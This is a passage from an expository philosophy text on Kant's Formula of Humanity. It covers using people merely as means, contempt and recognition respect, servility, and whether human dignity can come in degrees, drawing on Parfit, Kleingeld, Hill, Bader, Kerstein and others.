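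Reading "use" literally also causes trouble for the requirement to treat people as ends. In Kant's sentence, "use" governs both halves of the formula, so we are to *use* humanity always at the same time as an end. Martin Sticker argues in *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* (2022) that if Kleingeld's reading confines the prohibition to people we use, it must also confine the requirement to them. The formula would then give us no duties to help anyone we aren't using, such as the drowning swimmer, although Kant appeals to the formula to explain why we should help people like her.

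Sticker suggests reading the prohibition as about use and the requirement as about treatment in general. Kleingeld has since more or less accepted this. She thinks "treating" may be the right word for the requirement, because Kant describes it as promoting humanity and harmonising with it, and his examples of it aren't cases of use. Sticker's reading departs a little from Kant's wording, but it fits his examples, and without it the formula wouldn't cover neglect.

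### The gangster who pays for his coffee

Parfit gives a different account, on which whether an agent treats someone merely as a means depends on what the agent would be willing to do. He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever methods give the best data, however much pain they cause. The other uses only painless methods, though she knows they are less effective. Both use their animals, but only the first uses them merely as means. She does so even on a day when her experiment happens to be painless, because she would have hurt the animals if that had been slightly more convenient.

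An agent can accept the wrong limit on how they treat someone and still not treat that person merely as a means. Parfit's mother was on a boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s when bandits held it up. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. They may well have acted wrongly, but Parfit says they didn't treat her merely as a means.

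Parfit then imagines a gangster who regards most other people as mere means and would injure them whenever it benefited him. The gangster buys a cup of coffee. He would rob the seller if it were worth the trouble, much as he would smash a vending machine, but it isn't, so he pays. Parfit says that the gangster treats the coffee seller merely as a means but does nothing wrong in paying, and that only his attitude is wrong. The gangster could even be justified in bruising a stranger's leg if this were the only way to save his own child's life, although he would care nothing for the stranger.

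Parfit concludes that it's always wrong to *regard* people merely as means, but that this doesn't settle whether an act is wrong. He thinks harming someone without her consent is wrong unless it is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm isn't too great for that aim. Kleingeld says something similar about the would-be hero, whose act is permissible although his maxim isn't. But they disagree about White on the bridge. Parfit supposes that the bystander intends to run to the track and throw himself in front of the train in her place. Even if he arrives too late, Parfit says, he hasn't regarded her as a mere tool. That seems right about the bystander's attitude, but his willingness to die for her doesn't answer the complaint that he used her body without asking.

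This account has a loophole. If accepting any real loss for someone's sake is enough to avoid treating her *merely* as a means, then very little concern will do. A slaveholder would meet this standard if he let his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day because he felt slightly sorry for them, and lost a few bales of cotton as a result. In his later book *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit closes the loophole by adding a few words to the principle. According to *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013), a blog post on the book's ninth chapter, the revised principle makes it wrong to treat someone merely as a means or "to come close to doing that". The post says he added this because it is possible to treat someone as an end of minimal significance.

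Coming close to treating people merely as means is a matter of degree. One slaveholder might give up a few bales for his slaves and another half the harvest, and neither would be treating them quite merely as means. The two differ in their concern for their slaves, but it doesn't follow that one group of slaves is owed more than the other. Kleingeld's condition doesn't come in degrees. She counts a slaveholder who lets his slaves rest as using them merely as means, since whether they rest is still up to him. Her verdict is better for slavery, because any amount of kindness is compatible with owning people. But Parfit's idea, unlike hers, covers people who take someone's interests into account and still give them much too little weight.

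Parfit revised the principle again to avoid condemning the gangster's purchase, limiting it to acts that are also likely to harm the person. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* objects that the revised principle still condemns acts that aren't wrong. Suppose a woman agrees to suffer a small harm because this will spare her child a much greater one, and an egoist inflicts it only because someone is paying him. He harms her and treats her merely as a means, but his act isn't wrong. The post proposes instead that acts are wrong if they are incompatible with *full* appreciation of someone's rational nature and status as an end. The post admits that it's unclear what full appreciation demands, but the word "full" is useful for thinking about unequal regard, because people can give someone less than full appreciation without coming close to using her.

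### Irrelevant people, obstacles and negative ends

Mieth and Rosenthal (2022), in *Blind Spots in the Formula of Humanity*, argue that the focus on using people has hidden other wrongs that are just as important. They start from Kant's distinction between persons and things. We use things that are useful, ignore things that are useless, and remove things that are in the way. People can also regard a person as useful, useless, or in the way.

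Someone who makes a false promise or owns slaves treats people as tools, even though he needs their agency. The lender has to hand over the money and the slave has to pick the cotton, whereas someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley needs only the man's body. But Mieth and Rosenthal point out that the slaveholder would be just as happy with a machine, and the false promiser with money he found in the street.

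Someone can also fail to treat people as ends because they don't matter to him. A man who doesn't bother to help someone in dire need, or who drives recklessly because he doesn't care whom he endangers, acts as if nobody were there. It would be artificial to say that he uses these people. Some philosophers argue that he does, because ignoring them is a means to his ends. Mieth and Rosenthal reply that this would fit only someone who ignores a person on purpose, for example to provoke her.

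Other people are mistreated because they are obstacles. If a man wants a job that a colleague is likely to get, he might spread false rumours about her. Getting rid of her is a means to his end, but she herself isn't. He would have been better off if she had never existed, which is not true of the slaveholder and his slaves.

People can combine these attitudes. Mieth and Rosenthal borrow an example from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who describes how the masters of grand palaces gave their servants orders and otherwise looked through them, as if they were part of the equipment of the rooms, so the masters could do anything in front of them. A master treated his servant as a tool when he wanted wine, and as irrelevant the rest of the time. He may have paid the servant well and never raised his voice, and still have felt no embarrassment in front of him.

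A malicious person hurts or humiliates someone for its own sake, not because she is useful to him or in his way, and he isn't indifferent to her. Mieth and Rosenthal say that he treats her as a "negative end". She matters to him a great deal, and it matters to him that she is a person. A slaveholder could replace his slaves with machines, but a man who wants to humiliate his former wife can't do it to a machine.

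Kant would resist this extra category. He describes malice as the direct opposite of sympathy (6:459–460), but he traces it to self-love, saying that people feel their own good fortune more strongly when they compare it with someone else's disaster. If so, the malicious man is using his victim to feel better about himself. Mieth and Rosenthal reply that Kant applies "self-love" too widely. Someone who helps a stranger out of compassion acts on her own inclination, but she wants the stranger's good. Similarly, a malicious man may want his victim's suffering itself. They concede that much malice comes from wanting to place oneself above others, and they leave open whether anyone does evil purely for its own sake, which Kant thought impossible for human beings. Their point holds either way, because even a man who humiliates a woman to feel superior to her needs her to be a person, since he could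 not get that feeling from an object.

Malice is a failure of respect by someone who recognises that his victim is a person. Mieth and Rosenthal find this paradoxical because the malicious man acknowledges her as a person while denying her full recognition as one. (Whether cruel people actually see their victims as human is a question for psychologists.) Revenge is an exception, because an avenger regards the person he punishes as essentially his equal. So wronging someone badly doesn't require ranking her below oneself, although contempt does.

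Mieth and Rosenthal conclude that we must always treat others *also* as ends, and never merely as means, as irrelevant, as obstacles, as negative ends, or as any combination of these. Their list would rule out a hospital turning away one group's patients or experimenting on them. It less clearly rules out only making those patients wait longer than everyone else. The staff who do this don't ignore or hate the patients. They treat them also as ends, which is all that the word "also" requires, but they give the patients' lives too little weight.

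## What it means to regard someone as less of an end

Kant has no word for the attitude of the hospital staff who keep one group of patients waiting longer than everyone else. The closest attitude he discusses is contempt, which he defines in the *Metaphysics of Morals* as judging that something has no worth (6:462). To have contempt for other people is "to deny them the respect owed to human beings in general", which he says is always contrary to duty (6:463). He is more lenient about looking down on some people in comparison with others. He says that people sometimes can't help doing this inwardly, but that showing it is an offence.

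The hospital staff's attitude falls between these two. It is comparative, like looking down on someone, and leaves the patients with some worth. But like contempt, it concerns what the staff owe the patients as human beings, not how clever or honest the patients are.

Kant's examples of contempt include having dogs tear a man apart, but also calling someone's mistakes absurd, which is milder than his definition suggests. He thinks we should assume a mistaken judgment contains some truth and look for it, since nobody can show a man his error while denying that he has any understanding. Similarly, he thinks blame must never deny a vicious man all moral worth, because that would imply he could never improve.

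Kant also seems to approve of contempt in some cases. He calls the liar an object of contempt (6:429), and he allows people to brush aside a mocker's insults with contempt (6:467). Thomason (2013), in *Shame and Contempt in Kant's Moral Theory*, explains this by describing contempt as a dismissive attitude. When we hate someone, we take him seriously as a threat, but when we have contempt for him, we think he isn't worth taking seriously. Thomason argues that we may dismiss a person's self-conceit (his unwarranted demand for esteem) but not his humanity. This explanation fits the mocker better than the liar, who may not be conceited. But Kant says that we can find a person contemptible without finding the humanity in him contemptible (6:441).

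Kant treats contempt as a failure of respect, which he separates from love, or practical help. He holds that someone who fails in a duty of love merely lacks virtue and wrongs nobody, but someone who fails in a duty of respect denies others what they may rightfully claim (6:464). Suppose a man gives money to one beggar and walks past another. On Kant's view, walking past does not by itself wrong the second beggar. But if the man walked past because he thinks people like that matter less, he has also failed to respect the beggar, and so has wronged him.

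At 6:468 Kant allows respect to take different forms for people of different age, sex, birth, strength or rank. Some of these differences, he says, depend on arbitrary arrangements, and he leaves out the details because his book deals only with pure principles. A young man might give up his seat to an old one without thinking that the old man matters more. But societies have also used sex and birth to rank people, and Kant doesn't say whether a duke is owed more respect or only a different form of it. In *Respect for Humanity* (1994), the philosopher Thomas Hill reads Kant as holding that basic respect does not vary with heredity, social rank, talent or even moral goodness. On that reading, the differences Kant allows at 6:468 can only be differences in manners.

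### Two kinds of respect

Darwall's distinction between recognition respect and appraisal respect helped explain how Tralala could lose people's esteem without losing her claim to decent treatment. It also helps explain what the hospital staff get wrong. Lueck's *Contempt, Respect, and Recognition* gives everyday examples. People have recognition respect for a judge when they let her position limit what they do, by not interrupting, insulting or bribing her. An opera audience shows it to the singers by not taking phone calls or climbing on stage to join in. Bad judges and mediocre singers can expect this respect as much as good ones, and people can expect it simply because they are persons.

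Appraisal respect, by contrast, comes in degrees, and people have to earn it. If a student points out that her teacher forgot to take a mark off her exam, the teacher will respect her for her honesty, and will respect her more if losing the mark might make her fail than if she is heading for an A. Appraisal respect also doesn't call for any particular conduct, whereas someone who respects a judge as a judge knows that he mustn't bribe her.

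According to Lueck, recognition respect doesn't come in degrees, because either we give someone's being a person its proper weight or we don't. But failures of recognition respect can be larger or smaller. A man who hasn't fully repaid a hundred pounds might be one pound short or ninety, and the hospital staff can likewise fail to respect their patients by a little or a lot. To regard someone as less of an end is to fail in recognition respect without withholding it altogether.

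Philosophers disagree about which kind of respect contempt denies. People treated with contempt often become furious, and Lueck notes that Hobbes and other early modern writers thought nothing offended people more. This suggests that contempt denies a person's basic standing, since people can usually put up with a low opinion of their character. But the jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that giving someone a cheap present could show contempt, and giving her one is hardly a way of denying that she is a person.

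Michelle Mason and Alexandra Couto argue that contempt for a wrongdoer can even express recognition respect, because we feel it only towards people whom we hold responsible for what they do. Lueck rejects both analyses in favour of a theory of recognition drawn from the philosopher Axel Honneth, but Mason's example still shows why contempt alone isn't proof of unequal regard. In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Le Mépris*, a screenwriter seems to let a producer pursue his wife for the sake of his own career, and she comes to despise him and withdraws from him. She despises him for something he did and could have avoided, whereas people despised for belonging to a group have done nothing to bring it on and can do nothing to put it right.

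### Three ways of counting for less

The phrase "less of an end" could mean at least three things. The following list is this reference's own, not Kant's or Darwall's.

1. **Interests.** The person's interests get less weight than the same interests would get if someone else had them.
2. **Limits.** The limits on what others may do to the person give way sooner.
3. **Authority.** The person's consent, testimony and judgment about their own life count for less.

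The hospital staff discount their patients' interests, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a paramedic can treat only one of two injured people. Without treatment, Anna will suffer a harm of 12 on some scale, and Ben a harm of 10. If the paramedic gives their interests equal weight, she treats Anna. If she discounts Anna's interests by half, the harm to Anna counts as 6, and she treats Ben. She would then treat Anna only if Anna faced a harm of more than 20.

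The harm to Anna is 12 and the harm to Ben is 10, so the paramedic will treat Ben first if Anna's interests get less than five-sixths of their proper weight. If they get nine-tenths, the harm to Anna counts as 10.8, and she still goes first, so nobody watching would notice anything wrong. But if the harm to Ben had been 11, the paramedic would have treated him instead. A small discount therefore changes only close decisions. Regarding Anna as less of an end differs from denying her moral status altogether, because she still gets priority when she has enough at stake. If her interests had no weight at all, the paramedic would let her die to spare Ben a scratch.

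Kantians find this picture incomplete because restoring Anna's full weight doesn't ensure that anyone treats her as an end. The surgeon who takes a healthy man's organs can give everyone's interests equal weight, since he loses one life and saves five, and still use the man merely as a means. Hill calls dignity an "unconditional and nonquantitative value" and thinks it rules out some ways of treating people, however good the purpose. If he is right, the surgeon's mistake is to add up the lives at all, and the paramedic can't halve Anna's dignity because dignity isn't a quantity.

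Comparing how much weight people's interests get also leaves out who decides what those interests are. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagines a lord who takes away his serf's freedom and looks after him like a father, according to the lord's own ideas about what will make the serf happy. Kant asks whether this man is a benefactor at all, clearly expecting the answer no. The lord might give the serf's interests full weight, or even put them ahead of his own, but he doesn't let the serf say what they are.

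Even so, Kantians need some idea of weight. The paramedic breaks no promise to Anna and doesn't use her, and both patients want treatment. Kant tells people to make others' ends their own as far as possible, but that doesn't settle whom to help when they can't help everyone. If the paramedic chooses Ben because she thinks people like Anna matter less, the most natural way to describe her mistake is that she gave Anna's claim too little weight, whether or not anyone can put a number on that weight.

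The limits on how we treat people can give way sooner for some than for others. Suppose a research director would test a dangerous drug on unwilling prisoners to save a hundred lives, but on unwilling students only to save a million. She needn't care less about the prisoners' interests in general. She might visit them when they are ill and make sure that they are as well fed as the students. A strict Kantian would say that neither number is high enough and that she is prepared to wrong both groups, but she is prepared to wrong the prisoners to save far fewer lives. The limits can also be more ordinary. A police officer who always waits for a warrant before entering homes in one part of town, but walks straight in elsewhere, applies a weaker limit to some people than to others.

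A person's authority can count for less even when her interests count fully. A doctor might believe a man who reports chest pain but ask a woman with the same pain whether she has been feeling anxious. He cares just as much about her health but gives her word less credit. A manager might take a colleague's refusal as final and keep asking his secretary until she gives in. Parents might let one adult child run her own life but still make decisions for her equally capable brother because he uses a wheelchair.

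*Contempt, Community, and the Interruption of Sense* discusses an example of this kind of authority from Darwall's later work. If I step on your foot, you can demand that I move, and your demand is itself a reason for me to do so. You don't have to show that moving would increase total happiness. If I move only because I feel sorry for you, your foot will be just as comfortable, but I won't have acknowledged that you were entitled to tell me to move. On one reading of Kant, to have contempt for you is to refuse to treat you as someone who can make such demands, though the paper ultimately gives a different account of contempt.

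Hill makes a similar point about groups that others have stigmatised as inferior. They may have long received charity and since won much of what justice requires, yet still feel, rightly in his view, that they get no respect. He thinks they want others to recognise them fully as persons who have the same basic worth as anyone else and share the authority to decide how things ought to be.

In practice, people who discount someone's authority often end up neglecting her interests too. The doctor who doubts the woman's report will underestimate her pain and so give her less treatment, even though he gives equal weight to all the pain he believes in. From outside, he seems to care less about her. But the remedy is for him to believe her. Urging him to be more compassionate won't help, because he already is.

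People can also hold any of these attitudes without acting on them, just as Parfit's gangster pays for his coffee while regarding the seller as a mere means. None of this settles whether such regard could ever be correct, which depends on whether dignity comes in degrees and whether unequal abilities could justify unequal standing.

### Treatment that only looks unequal

Much unequal treatment doesn't involve regarding anyone as less of an end. A father who could prevent a harm of 10 to his daughter or a harm of 12 to a stranger will probably help his daughter, and few people would blame him. He makes the same choice as the paramedic who discounted Anna's interests, but for a different reason. He helps his daughter because she is his, and he'd expect the stranger's father to do the same for his own child. He doesn't think that everybody should put his daughter first. If he were in charge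 of a hospital waiting list and moved her to the top, he would be claiming a priority for her that other people's children don't have.

A mother who holds her screaming two-year-old still for a vaccination overrules his judgment about his own body. His authority counts for less than an adult's. Kant accepts this, exempting minors and people who are mentally deranged from his rule that we can benefit others only according to their own ideas of happiness. Hill likewise says the presumption of full recognition needs qualifying for infants. But the child's interests still count fully. His mother is acting for his sake, and she may not sell him or experiment on him. She also overrules him because of something that is true of every two-year-old, as it once was of her. The same reasoning fails for adults who can already judge for themselves, as when a lord claims a parent's power over his serfs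 by saying they are like children.

Punishing someone takes away some of his ordinary protections, but it need not mean regarding him as less of an end. A thief in prison is there because of what he did, and the same law would imprison anyone else for it. Punishing him also treats him as responsible. The philosopher P. F. Strawson, whom Lueck quotes, contrasts this with viewing someone as an object "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". A judge regards a thief as less of an end if she gives him a longer sentence than she would give a man from a better family for the same theft. A society does the same if it punishes some people in ways it would find too degrading for others.

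Low esteem is the easiest of these to mistake for unequal regard, because both involve ranking people. Thinking that someone is dishonest, dull or a bad cook is at most a failure of appraisal respect, and it may be accurate. Dean (2012), in *A Plausible Kantian Argument Against Moralism*, collects the passages in which Kant says that our duties to others don't depend on what we think of their characters. Everyone must help others "whether or not one finds them worthy of love" (6:450). Dean notes that this makes sense partly because we see only what people do, never their motives, so we can never be certain of their characters. He thinks Kant goes beyond this, since he also forbids prying into people's morals and spreading malicious gossip, even when it is true. Dean connects these duties to Kant's view that judging others harshly gets in the way of improving oneself.

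Low esteem for someone becomes regarding him as less of an end when it affects how seriously we take claims that have nothing to do with his fault. An employer who thinks badly of a clerk's arithmetic may refuse to let him do the accounts. But if for that reason he also takes the clerk's complaints about a dangerous staircase less seriously, he is treating the clerk himself as less important. Wronging someone by mistake is different. *Contempt, Community, and the Interruption of Sense* imagines a teacher who gives a student too low a grade because he forgot to record one of her homework marks. He has wronged her, but it would be odd to say that he had shown contempt for her.

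Strong disagreement can be disrespectful, but telling someone she is wrong, and giving reasons, assumes that she can follow them. Hill says that moral argument, however angry, is addressed to a person as "one of us", while contempt is a deep dismissal that signals the conversation is over. So a man who argues all evening with his sister about her religion may respect her more than if he smiled and changed the subject because he thought there was no point in reasoning with her. He would show less regard for her if he wouldn't let her answer, or if he thought that being wrong about God made her unfit to decide how to bring up her children.

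### A check, and where it fails

In all of these cases it helps to ask whether the same claim would get the same weight if it came from a member of the favoured group. We change only the person's group and keep everything relevant to the claim the same, such as the size of the harm, the evidence for it, and what the person has done. If the hospital staff made this patient wait three hours but would have seen a patient from another group with the same illness within an hour, they have failed this check.

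The check sorts most of the earlier cases correctly. The father passes because he would help his daughter ahead of a stranger from his own town just as he would ahead of a foreigner. He fails if he would give a stranger from his own town a lift to hospital but leave a foreigner at the roadside. The mother passes because she would hold any child of hers still for a vaccination. The judge who gives a poor thief a longer sentence fails, and so does the doctor who asks only women about anxiety, even though he has no ill will towards them.

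The check helps us decide what evidence to look for, but we usually can't observe what would have happened. One long wait is weak evidence, because the staff may have been busy, so we need to compare many similar patients to find a pattern. The check also doesn't reveal people's motives. Suppose a nurse secretly thinks some patients matter less, but follows the queue exactly because she is afraid of losing her job. In practice she gives every claim the same weight, so she passes unless we also ask what she would do with nobody watching.

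The check works worst when nobody in the favoured group could make the claim. Suppose a hospital run by men offers excellent pain relief after operations but none to women in labour. The managers can truthfully say that they would treat a man in labour the same way. Since they would give his claim the same weight as a woman's, namely none, the hospital passes the check when it should fail.

We could repair the check by comparing similar claims instead of identical ones. Labour and operations both hurt, for example, but the hospital relieves only the pain of operations. Someone then has to decide which claims are similar enough. The managers might say that labour is natural and that women have always coped with it, and they may think so because they don't take women's pain seriously enough. The attitude we wanted to detect would then help decide the result. We'd have to ask instead whether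 the managers' reasons for treating the two pains differently are good, and whether they would accept the same reasons for leaving their own pain untreated, such as the pain of kidney stones, which are also natural. Writers on equal consideration in law and policy face the same difficulty in deciding what counts as a like case.

### People who rank themselves lower

People can also regard themselves as less of an end, which Kant calls servility (6:434–437). He says that a human being, as an animal, is of little significance and has an ordinary value, like the other products of the earth. As a person, he is above all price and can value himself as everyone else's equal. Kant concludes that we shouldn't let others trample on our rights with impunity, accept favours we could do without, or kneel, even to show reverence for heavenly things. He also thinks that crying out in pain is unworthy of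 a human being. This last rule seems to be more about toughness than equality, since someone can scream in a dentist's chair without thinking that the dentist matters more than she does.

Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) is the best-known modern discussion of the subject. Hill observes that servility seems to be as much a vice as arrogance, but that it's unclear what anybody has to complain about if servile people sacrifice only their own interests. *Self-Respect Is Incomplete Without Respect for Others* (Zhao, 2026) summarises Hill's three characters. An Uncle Tom believes that black people cannot have the same rights as white people, a self-deprecating man thinks that he has to earn his rights, and a deferential wife devotes herself to serving her husband.

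Hill's deferential wife buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She willingly moves to another city so he can have a more attractive job, and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She discounts herself in every way that other people could, by giving her interests less weight, setting hardly any limits on what he may ask, and giving her own judgment about how to live almost no authority.

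Hill's answer is that these people lack respect for their own rights. Some misunderstand what rights they have, and others know their rights but place a comparatively low value on them. Their merits are irrelevant to this. The deferential wife might be proud of her cooking and good taste, and think highly of herself as a wife. In Darwall's terms, she can have plenty of appraisal respect for herself but very little recognition respect.

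A person can sacrifice her own interests without being servile. Like the deferential wife, another woman might move for her husband's job and leave her friends behind, but do so because she loves him and has decided that the move matters more to him than to her. She thinks that she was entitled to say no, and that her husband should have accepted it if she had. She believes that she has given up something that was hers to give, while the deferential wife doesn't think that she has given anything up.

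Zhao thinks Hill's account leaves out what makes servility blameworthy. On this view, servile people deny their own dignity, which goes beyond making a mistake about their rights. The philosopher Robin Dillon calls this a "deliberate and so culpable" devaluing of oneself. That may be true of a courtier who grovels to get a title, but it seems harsh to say this of a woman who has heard since childhood that wives exist to serve their husbands, because she never chose to value herself less. Zhao softens the charge by arguing that a self-respecting person will feel sympathy for people who can't resist when others violate their rights.

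Her husband has no such excuse. Kant says that whoever makes himself a worm can't complain when people step on him, but Zhao denies that this lets the husband take whatever his wife offers. Dignity can't be waived, so someone who gives up her claim to respect doesn't release others from their duty to respect her. Kant's remark is compatible with this if we take it literally, since he says only that the worm can't complain, not that anyone may step on it. Even so, the remark is hard to accept in the wife's case, because she would have every right to complain if she came to see that her husband had taken advantage of her for twenty years.

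Kant thought arrogance and servility were closely connected. An arrogant man demands that others think little of themselves in comparison with him, and Kant says he would never expect this unless he were ready to grovel himself if his luck changed (6:465–466). Zhao develops the idea by arguing that arrogant people also lack self-respect, because they think their worth depends on being above somebody. Kant's psychological claim is doubtful, since some arrogant people have lost everything and remained arrogant. But he is right that the arrogant man and the groveller both believe some people are worth more than others, and differ only about where they themselves rank.

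Servility also makes unequal regard harder to find, because people who have accepted a lower rank won't report it. If someone asked the deferential wife whether her husband treated her fairly, she would probably say yes.

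## Whether dignity allows more and less

Kant thinks that arrogant people and grovellers are both wrong to rank people by worth. Kantians often explain the mistake by saying that nobody could have more dignity than anybody else. Their explanation starts from Kant's distinction between price and dignity (4:434–435).

1. Whatever has a price has an equivalent, which can take its place without loss.
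2. Persons have dignity, which is above all price and has no equivalent.
3. So nobody may trade a person for anything.
4. So no person has more dignity than another.

Price in this sense depends on usefulness, as Bader explains, so persons have a price as well as dignity. A fast mason has a higher price than a slow one, but no more dignity. So the first three steps rule out one common way of ranking people, by their usefulness, but not every way.

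### Ranks above price

The members of a society could believe that no amount of land or gold makes up for the loss of a human life, and also that a noble's life matters more than a commoner's. We can represent their view by giving everything two numbers and comparing the second numbers only when the first are the same, as a dictionary uses the second letters of words only when the first letters match.

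| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A field | 0 | 500 |
| A palace | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| A commoner | 1 | 1 |
| A noble | 1 | 2 |

The commoner outranks even a thousand palaces because his first number is higher. Nobody in this society would sell him at any price. But if a boat has only one seat left, the noble gets it. So commoners are beyond price but still less of an end than nobles.

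A Kantian could reply that these people don't really accept step 2. They would think it a gain if a noble took a commoner's place, so they think someone better than an equivalent could replace the commoner. This reply works only if "no equivalent" means that not even another person can replace someone. But that reading also rules out equal worth, because two people of equal worth would be each other's equivalents. Tenenbaum (2023) accepts this in *Can't Kant Count?*. He says that nobody has more or less value than anybody else, but that Kant must also deny, in an important sense, that two people's value is equal.

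If dignity means only that no thing is equivalent to a person, some persons could still rank above others. If it also means that no person is equivalent to another, persons have neither ranks nor equal worth.

Kant's text doesn't clearly favour either reading. He says at 4:435 that we can't bring dignity into comparison without assailing its holiness. Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, adds "with price" after "comparison", which fits the passage, since it is about price. Tenenbaum applies Kant's words to weighing one child's life against two. But Kant also says that a person can value himself as everyone else's equal, which would be strange if he thought that persons couldn't be compared in any respect.

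### Incomparable doesn't mean equal

Suppose a woman can't say whether her oldest friendship or her career matters more to her. If they mattered exactly equally, a pay rise of one pound a year would make her career matter more. It wouldn't, so they aren't equal, even though neither matters more.

If persons are incomparable in this way, nobles are wrong to say that they are worth more than commoners, but commoners are also wrong to claim equal worth, which is what people who complain of unequal regard usually want to claim. A lifeguard who always saves nobles first could defend himself by admitting that nobles aren't worth more, but adding that he may choose either of two incomparable options and so chooses the noble every time.

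Kantians would want to answer that he should give both swimmers an equal chance. In *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources*, Kerstein (2024) attributes a view of this kind to what he calls Orthodox Kantianism. If two patients need the same ventilator, Orthodox Kantians would presumably draw lots, since saving one because she will live longer would imply that she is worth more. This answer is attractive, but it assumes that both patients have an equal claim to the ventilator, which doesn't follow from incomparability.

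Walden argues that persons have infinite, and therefore incomparable, value. On this argument, no possible thing is worth more than a person, but for any finite amount of value, something could be worth more, such as a serum that cures enough diseases. So a person's value must be infinite. If infinite quantities can't be compared with other quantities, the value of persons is incomparable. The last premise is hard to accept without further argument, because mathematicians routinely compare infinite collections. For example, there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Even if the premise is true, the argument would again show that persons are incomparable in value, not that they are equal.

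Another view, which Walden attributes to the philosopher David Velleman, is that we could compare persons but shouldn't. On this view, properly appreciating a person means considering him alone, much as a good mother refuses to say which of her children is worth more. This explains what is wrong with the nobles' attitude, but it is less helpful to a paramedic, who has to choose between people and can't consider each of them alone.

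### Persons as preeminent

Kerstein rejects Orthodox Kantianism because he thinks it gives the wrong answer in some medical cases. In one, a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, a girl of 13 who would live for decades and a man of 60 who would live for a few years. Kerstein thinks the hospital may simply save the girl.

Kerstein proposes that persons have *preeminent* worth, meaning that nothing else, in any amount, is worth as much as one person. No number of cats could outweigh a person, but twenty people can be worth more than one. Allocators may also try to preserve the most years of life as a person, so they may save the girl. Kerstein grants that this implies she is in some way more valuable than the man. His view therefore has the same structure as the two-number table, with expected years in place of noble birth.

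Years of life are a far better reason for saving someone than noble birth. Kerstein also denies that poor health, lack of achievement or even wrongdoing lowers anyone's intrinsic worth. He compares choosing whom to save to choosing which of two great paintings to preserve. Choosing the one that will last longer doesn't imply that the other is less beautiful.

But a patient, unlike a painting, seems to have a claim to an equal chance. In another of Kerstein's cases, two seven-year-olds, Abby and Bethany, need the same ventilator and are equally likely to survive with it. Bethany comes from a very disadvantaged neighbourhood and has a condition, such as diabetes, that will make her life about twenty years shorter than Abby's. On Kerstein's account, the hospital may save Abby straightaway or give both girls an equal chance, but saving Bethany straightaway to make up for her disadvantage would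 fail to respect Abby's dignity. So Bethany could lose the ventilator because of poor health that may itself result from where she grew up. Even if nobody in the hospital thinks she matters less, a rule that counts years will often favour people who have already been luckier.

### Dignity as membership

Bader thinks the problem comes from treating dignity as a kind of value. Even an infinite or incomparable value would only stop us from trading persons for things. Dignity would still seem to be commensurable with itself, so we could trade some persons for others. Bader quotes Robert Nozick, who said that on such a view Kant should have told us to *minimize* the use of humanity simply as a means. We might then have to use one person merely as a means to stop a criminal from using five. David Cummiskey has defended a view of this sort, which he calls Kantian consequentialism, but most Kantians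 want to avoid it.

On Bader's account, dignity is a status. Kant requires our maxims to be universalizable, meaning that everyone could act on them. But "everyone" means nothing until we know who is included, just as "everyone has arrived" means nothing until we know who was invited. To have dignity is to be included, so when a man deals with another person, his maxim has to be one that she could also act on towards him, a requirement that doesn't apply when he deals with a hammer.

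Membership of this kind doesn't come in degrees. It resembles a seat on a committee that must decide unanimously, where someone either has a seat or doesn't, and all members have the same veto. The nobles would therefore be wrong to claim a larger share of it. The hospital staff who keep one group of patients waiting would also be mistaken about those patients. The staff could regard them as less of an end, but the patients couldn't be less of one.

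This may not close the gap. A duke might act on the maxim of giving orders to people of lower birth. The maxim seems to fail because a peasant can't give orders to the duke. But the duke can reply that anyone could act on it, since the peasant may give orders to anyone born lower than himself. A surgeon's maxim has the same form. Because she has the training, she operates on people who need surgery, and they could operate on her if they had the training and she were ill.

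Bader says that members must coordinate with one another and may not treat one another as subordinates, so he would reject the duke's maxim. He is surely right about the duke. But to distinguish the duke from the surgeon, we must already know that training is a good reason for different treatment and birth isn't, and we can't learn that from the idea of membership. Membership does require the duke to defend his reason, since he can no longer simply say that he has more dignity than the peasant.

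Bader argues against value on the grounds that nothing can call for both respect and promotion, because we respect things that already exist and promote states of affairs that don't exist yet. Formosa, in *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection*, thinks that persons call for both, because we should defer to people's authority over their own lives and also protect and develop their rational abilities. He therefore takes dignity to be both a rank and a value, since the rank that persons hold is that of having absolute worth. He says that this "status dignity" doesn't come in degrees, unlike the "achievement dignity" that people earn by acting well, which is close to what Hay means by dignity. But this is closer to a definition than an argument, since the nobles would answer that they have a different status from commoners.

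### Dignity as elevation

According to Sensen, in *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity*, Kant uses "dignity" to say that one thing stands above another. What it stands above, and why, depends on the context. A king stands above his subjects, for example, and human beings stand above the rest of nature.

If dignity is a rank, the word alone doesn't rule out degrees, since people have long used ranks to place some human beings above others. The Romans used *dignitas* for the high standing of a privileged few. But everyone can hold the same rank. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Formosa discusses, argues that modern law has raised everyone to the rank that nobles used to have. Similarly, if human dignity is a standing above the rest of nature, all human beings can have it equally.

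For Sensen, the standing is equal because of the moral law. In Kumar's summary, Sensen thinks that human beings have dignity because the law demands respect for them, rather than the other way round. Baiasu's *Dignity, Law and Value* describes the general principle behind this, that values depend on moral laws. On this reading, whether some people have more dignity depends on whether the law demands more respect for them than for others. Nothing in the formula of humanity suggests that it does. This is a better argument for equality than the argument from price, because it rests on what Kant tells us to do instead of on the meaning of "dignity".

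Kumar doubts that the moral law is the whole source of human dignity. Kant calls morality the "condition" under which a rational being can be an end in itself, but a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. Kant also writes that *autonomy*, the power to give oneself the law, is the ground of the dignity of human nature and every other rational nature (4:436). If Kumar is right, equal dignity depends partly on something in people, so we also have to ask whether everyone has that something equally.

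### One life against five

A choice between lives shows how much these readings differ. The philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person or five, and said he would flip a coin. He thought an outcome could be better for somebody, but not simply better. Most people think he should save the five.

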